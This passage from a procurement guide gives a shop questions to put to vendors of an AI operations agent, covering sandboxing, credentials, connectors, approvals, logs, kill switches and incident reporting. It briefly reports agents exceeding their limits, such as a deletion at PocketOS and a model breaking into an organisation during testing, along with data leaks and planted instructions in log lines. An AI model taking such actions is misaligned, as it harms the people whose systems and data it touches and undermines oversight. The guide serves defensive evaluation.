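|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the agent's code run, and what do we share with your other customers? | A diagram that marks every boundary, and a demonstration in which the agent's code fails to reach a second test account | "Everything runs in isolated containers." Ask whether customers share a kernel, a database or a login service | Anthropic, Microsoft |
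| Whose identity does the agent use, who can instruct it, and when does its access expire? | The role and token settings, and a demonstration in which an unauthorised colleague gets no reply | "It has only the access it needs." Ask what happens when a task needs more | NVIDIA, Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| Can the model or the sandbox ever see a password or key? | A trial with a fake credential, then a search for it in the prompts, sandbox, logs and memory | "We encrypt all secrets." Ask where the decrypted copy goes | NVIDIA, Anthropic |

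Microsoft's documentation for Azure SRE Agent answers all three questions unusually fully. Each agent has its own microVM group, storage account and network proxy, and each customer has a separate database. These details answer the question about sharing well, but a buyer should keep asking questions. The flaw that let outsiders read agents' conversations came from improper authentication, which a diagram of separate machines wouldn't have revealed.

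Microsoft explains that the agent first tries an operation with its own account. If that account lacks permission, the product asks the user to approve the action and then carries it out with the user's credentials, which it doesn't keep afterwards. This fallback is convenient, but it lets the agent exceed its own role's permissions. If a senior engineer at the shop approves one of these prompts without reading it, the agent could delete a server that night-operations has no permission to touch. The shop should ask whether it can turn the fallback off.

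Tokens for the agent's own account last about an hour, which limits what a thief can do with a copy. But the software renews them automatically, so the agent keeps its access until the shop removes the permission itself. The shop should therefore also ask whether a permission can be granted with an end date.

A vendor can have a good credential broker and still let secrets into storage. Microsoft says its agent discards raw query results when a conversation ends and never writes them to permanent storage. But the agent keeps the conversations until someone deletes them, along with summaries of what it has learned. The customer's password that the agent once copied into its memory could survive in either place, so the search for the fake credential has to include the agent's memory.

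### Network access and connectors

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that needs a follow-up | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach by default, and which traffic ignores our rules? | The default settings, a written list of exceptions, and a blocked test request in our own firewall's records | "We allow only approved domains." Ask whether the agent could use another customer's account at one of those domains | Anthropic, Microsoft |
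| Who can change a connector after we approve it, and how will we find out? | A list of the functions turned on, a fixed version where possible, and a contract term on notice of changes | "We review every connector." Ask whether the review happens again after each update | Anthropic, Australian Cyber Security Centre |

The follow-up question about other customers' accounts comes from the leak in Claude Cowork, where files left through Anthropic's own approved address. Before that leak, Anthropic could have truthfully said that Cowork contacted only approved addresses. A better test is for the buyer to create a second account with the same service, give the agent that account's key, and check that the proxy rejects an upload.

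A buyer should ask the vendor for a written list of exceptions to the agent's containment, because the product's main description may leave them out. For example, Azure SRE Agent's strictest network mode still sends connector traffic over the public internet. The buyer should also ask which mode a new agent starts in, since many customers will never change it.

For connectors, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend a register of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions. They also refer buyers to American guidance on software bills of materials, which are inventories of the parts inside a product. An inventory helps the shop quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects its agent. It is less useful for a remote connector, because the operator can change the parts without telling anyone. In that case, the shop has to rely on the contract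 and on switching off functions it hasn't reviewed.

### Approvals, logs and revocation

In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent*, Goli (2026) observes that security teams can say what an agent may do, and asks whether they can prove what it did. A vendor's list of permissions covers only what the agent may do, so the buyer also needs to see a complete record of at least one real task, preferably one in which something went wrong.

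| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that needs a follow-up | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions wait for approval, and who decides that? | The policy itself, and a trial in which the agent tries to delete a test service by every route it has | "A human is always in the loop." Ask what the person sees, and what happens if nobody answers | Australian Cyber Security Centre |
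| Can we prove what the agent did, and who else can read the record? | The full record of one trial task, in our own log system, after the agent has tried to alter it | "We keep complete logs." Ask for how long, and whether they include the text the agent read | Goli, Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| How fast can we cut off the agent, and what keeps running afterwards? | A timed demonstration with a job in the queue and a copy of the token on another machine | "There's a stop button." Ask whether it revokes credentials or only ends the session | CoSAI, Staufer and colleagues |

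The six agencies say that the agent should have no permission to write to its logs, and that a person should review any request to delete them before it goes ahead. Azure SRE Agent sends its operating records to a monitoring account that the customer sets up. This is a good arrangement because the customer decides who can read the records and how long to keep them. The vendor may also hold copies of the conversations, so the customer should ask which of the vendor's staff can open them.

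A documented stop control may be too blunt to use. Staufer and colleagues found that on some business platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An engineer who has to shut down the customer-service agent to stop the operations agent may hesitate and lose time.

CoSAI recommends testing stop controls every quarter for agents that people supervise closely, and monthly or after each deployment for the most autonomous ones. One example in its framework allows ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation. That would be very fast compared with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but too slow to have stopped the deletion at PocketOS. Even if a vendor advertises a fast stop control, the shop should ask what limits the damage an agent can do before anyone uses that control.

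### Tests, updates and incidents

Vendors often show test results for their model, which buyers can easily mistake for tests of the product. VentureBeat (2026) describes four incidents within 50 days that tests of a model would not have caught. In one, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, an open-source program that passes requests to AI models. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. The attack led to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the thieves took four terabytes of data.

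VentureBeat proposes asking whether the vendor tests its own release pipeline (the systems that build and publish its software) by attacking it, and requesting the date and scope of the last test. A vendor's inability to supply either counts as a finding.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Answer that needs a follow-up | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did you last test, who tested it, and when? | A report with the product version, the date, the scope and the faults still open | "Our model passed its red-team tests." Ask whether anyone attacked the agent with its tools, and the pipeline that delivers it | VentureBeat, Staufer and colleagues |
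| Who supplies your model and other parts, and will you warn us before they change? | A list of subcontractors, a notice period in the contract, and a demonstration of a return to the previous version | "You always get the latest model." Ask whether we can test it first | GovRAMP, *Questions to ask AI suppliers* |
| How soon will you tell us about an incident, and who does what? | A contract term with a deadline, a named contact and each party's duties | "We promptly notify affected customers." Ask who decides which customers are affected | *Questions to ask AI suppliers* |

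GovRAMP considers it a strong answer if a vendor lets customers stay on one model version or return to an earlier one. This would give the shop time to test a new model against its collection of malicious log lines before the model gets access to checkout. But newer models have mostly become better at resisting planted instructions, so a few weeks' notice of a change is probably worth more to the shop than the right to keep an old model for a year. The notice should also cover changes to safeguards, because one of Anthropic's safeguards made its agents easier to deceive in coding tasks.

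The buyer should check when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. If a vendor promises to notify customers within three days of discovering a breach, the buyer could still wait months to hear about it, because discovery can be slow. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into a real organisation during testing. The buyer can't contract for instant discovery, but it can ask how the vendor would detect a breach, and it can keep its own records for longer than seven months.

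Subcontractors need the same deadline as the vendor. If the model maker has 30 days to tell the agent vendor, and the vendor has another three to tell the shop, the shop could wait 33 days despite the vendor's three-day promise.

### How the published questionnaires compare

A buyer can start from a published questionnaire. The longest is the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), in which a vendor answers questions about its controls, with space to justify each answer and supply evidence.

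| Document | Form | Most useful for | Main gap for an agent with credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ | 320 questions on 247 controls | A systematic check of the vendor's whole security programme | Its underlying controls were designed for AI services in general |
| GovRAMP's guide | A few pages of questions, with examples of strong answers | Whether the product can act or only read, and notice of model changes | Nothing on sandboxes or the agent's own credentials |
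| *Questions to ask AI suppliers* | Nine topics, with points to put in the contract | Subcontractors, incidents, and what happens when the customer leaves | Little on technical limits |
| CoSAI's evidence list | A minimum set of documents for each type of vendor | Asking each supplier for the right papers | No penetration test in the minimum for agent vendors |

The 320 questions are based on the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which divides its controls among the model maker, the cloud host, two kinds of service provider and the customer. This division helps a buyer avoid asking the agent vendor questions that only the model maker can answer. But the alliance acknowledges in its paper on agents that sub-agents, lasting memory and tools that cross company boundaries raise accountability questions the matrix doesn't currently cover. A vendor could therefore complete the whole form without explaining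 who is accountable for a sub-agent.

Vendors can publish their answers in the alliance's registry as a self-assessment or have an outside auditor certify them. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes these as Levels 1 and 2 of the same scheme. A buyer told only that a vendor is "in the registry" should ask which level it has reached.

Bregkou also compares the matrix with AIUC-1, a certification designed for AI agents. AIUC-1 has no equivalent for 104 of the matrix's 247 controls. Of these, 97 cover general matters such as building security and staff computers, which AIUC-1 leaves to other standards by design. The other seven include testing the response to AI incidents. A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate therefore needs a general security certificate as well, and the shop should still ask when the vendor last rehearsed its response to an AI incident.

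In its evidence list, CoSAI expects a cloud host to supply a summary of a penetration test, but its minimum for an agent vendor is documents about the agent's behaviour and override controls, plus a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines how a company's security controls worked over a period. A buyer should ask the agent vendor for a penetration test too, because IBM's testers found serious faults in two agent products that had passed formal reviews.

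For the shop, the Australian document is the easiest to use and would produce the best contract, but the shop would learn almost nothing from it about where the tokens are. The shop could add the eleven groups of questions above and skip the 320 questions, unless it is buying for a business large enough to have someone read the answers.

### What a good answer can't prove

Sridhar (2026), in *Nobody Trusts the Security Questionnaire. We Rely on It Anyway*, calls the usual process "a self-assessment the sender distrusts and the receiver accepts". The vendor wants the sale and chooses how to word its answers, and the buyer often lacks the time or skill to check them.

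It is better to ask a vendor how many of its devices have a defence than whether it has the defence at all, because a truthful yes can mislead. In May 2026, malicious software from a hijacked open-source project reached two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI had begun to strengthen its defences after an earlier attack, but those two devices hadn't yet received the new settings. A week before the theft, OpenAI could truthfully have told a customer that it had such defences.

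Signatures and certificates can be accurate without showing that a product is safe. The malicious packages in that attack carried valid proof of where they came from because the attackers had taken over the project's real release process. A vendor's certificate can likewise be accurate but not cover the agent, particularly if the vendor launched the agent after the audit.

GovRAMP suggests asking for documents the vendor already has instead of sending another form. This saves everyone time, and a document written for another purpose is less likely to make the vendor look better than it is. But the documents GovRAMP lists are a model card, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a standard vendor template and a statement of alignment with NIST's framework for AI risk, and none of these would normally show what the shop's restart token can do.

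The vendor also can't answer for the shop's own settings. A product may support narrow roles, strict network rules and approval for every deletion, but a hurried engineer can still connect it with an administrator's key. The shop should ask itself the same questions after installation and test the answers with the live settings. Testing the product itself is also the best option for a small buyer that can't persuade a large vendor to give a demonstration or change a contract. The buyer can open a trial account, connect the agent to a copy of the shop with invented customers, and run most of the demonstrations.

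### What the answers justify for the operations agent

If the shop grants access in stages, as the six agencies advise, each stage depends on both the vendor's answers and the shop's own preparations:

| Access | What the vendor has to show | What the shop has to have ready |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | Separation from other customers, secrets outside the sandbox, a complete list of network exceptions, and logs the shop can export | Logs with most personal data removed, a read-only token, and a list of people who may use the agent |
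| Restart checkout | All of that, plus a recent test of the agent with its tools, a successful timed revocation, and notice of model changes | A token limited to checkout, and a limit of three restarts per alert that the platform enforces |
| Roll back releases | All of that, plus approval rules that cover every route to a rollback | A release system that detects database changes made by hand, and a backup that someone has recently restored |

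The shop should refuse the product if it works only with an administrator's key, if the vendor won't say where the code runs or who its subcontractors are, or if the shop can't cut off the agent without the vendor's help. A total score could hide any of these problems. A vendor that gave excellent answers to ten of eleven questions but required an administrator's key would score about 91%, even though its agent could delete the order database.

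An agent with read-only access can still send customers' addresses to a stranger, so the vendor needs good answers about secrets and network access from the first day. The answers about approvals can wait until the agent can take actions that need approval.

Suppose a vendor runs each customer's code in its own microVM, keeps all tokens in a broker and exports its logs. Its last penetration test is 14 months old and covered the website where customers manage their accounts, not the agent. The vendor also changes models without notice. The shop could reasonably let this agent read logs and write a diagnosis for the engineer on call. It shouldn't grant the restart token until the vendor has had the agent tested and agreed to give notice before changing models. If the vendor declines, the agent is still useful, but the engineer has to act on its diagnosis, even at night.

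Even perfect answers from a vendor would not yet justify letting the agent perform rollbacks without approval. The shop's release system still misses database changes made by hand, and only the shop can fix that. Until it does, the agent can propose a rollback, but an engineer has to approve it.

The shop should also decide in advance what would make it revoke access. For example, if the vendor changes the model without the promised notice, the shop can revoke the restart and release tokens the same day and leave the agent with its log token while the engineers rerun their tests.
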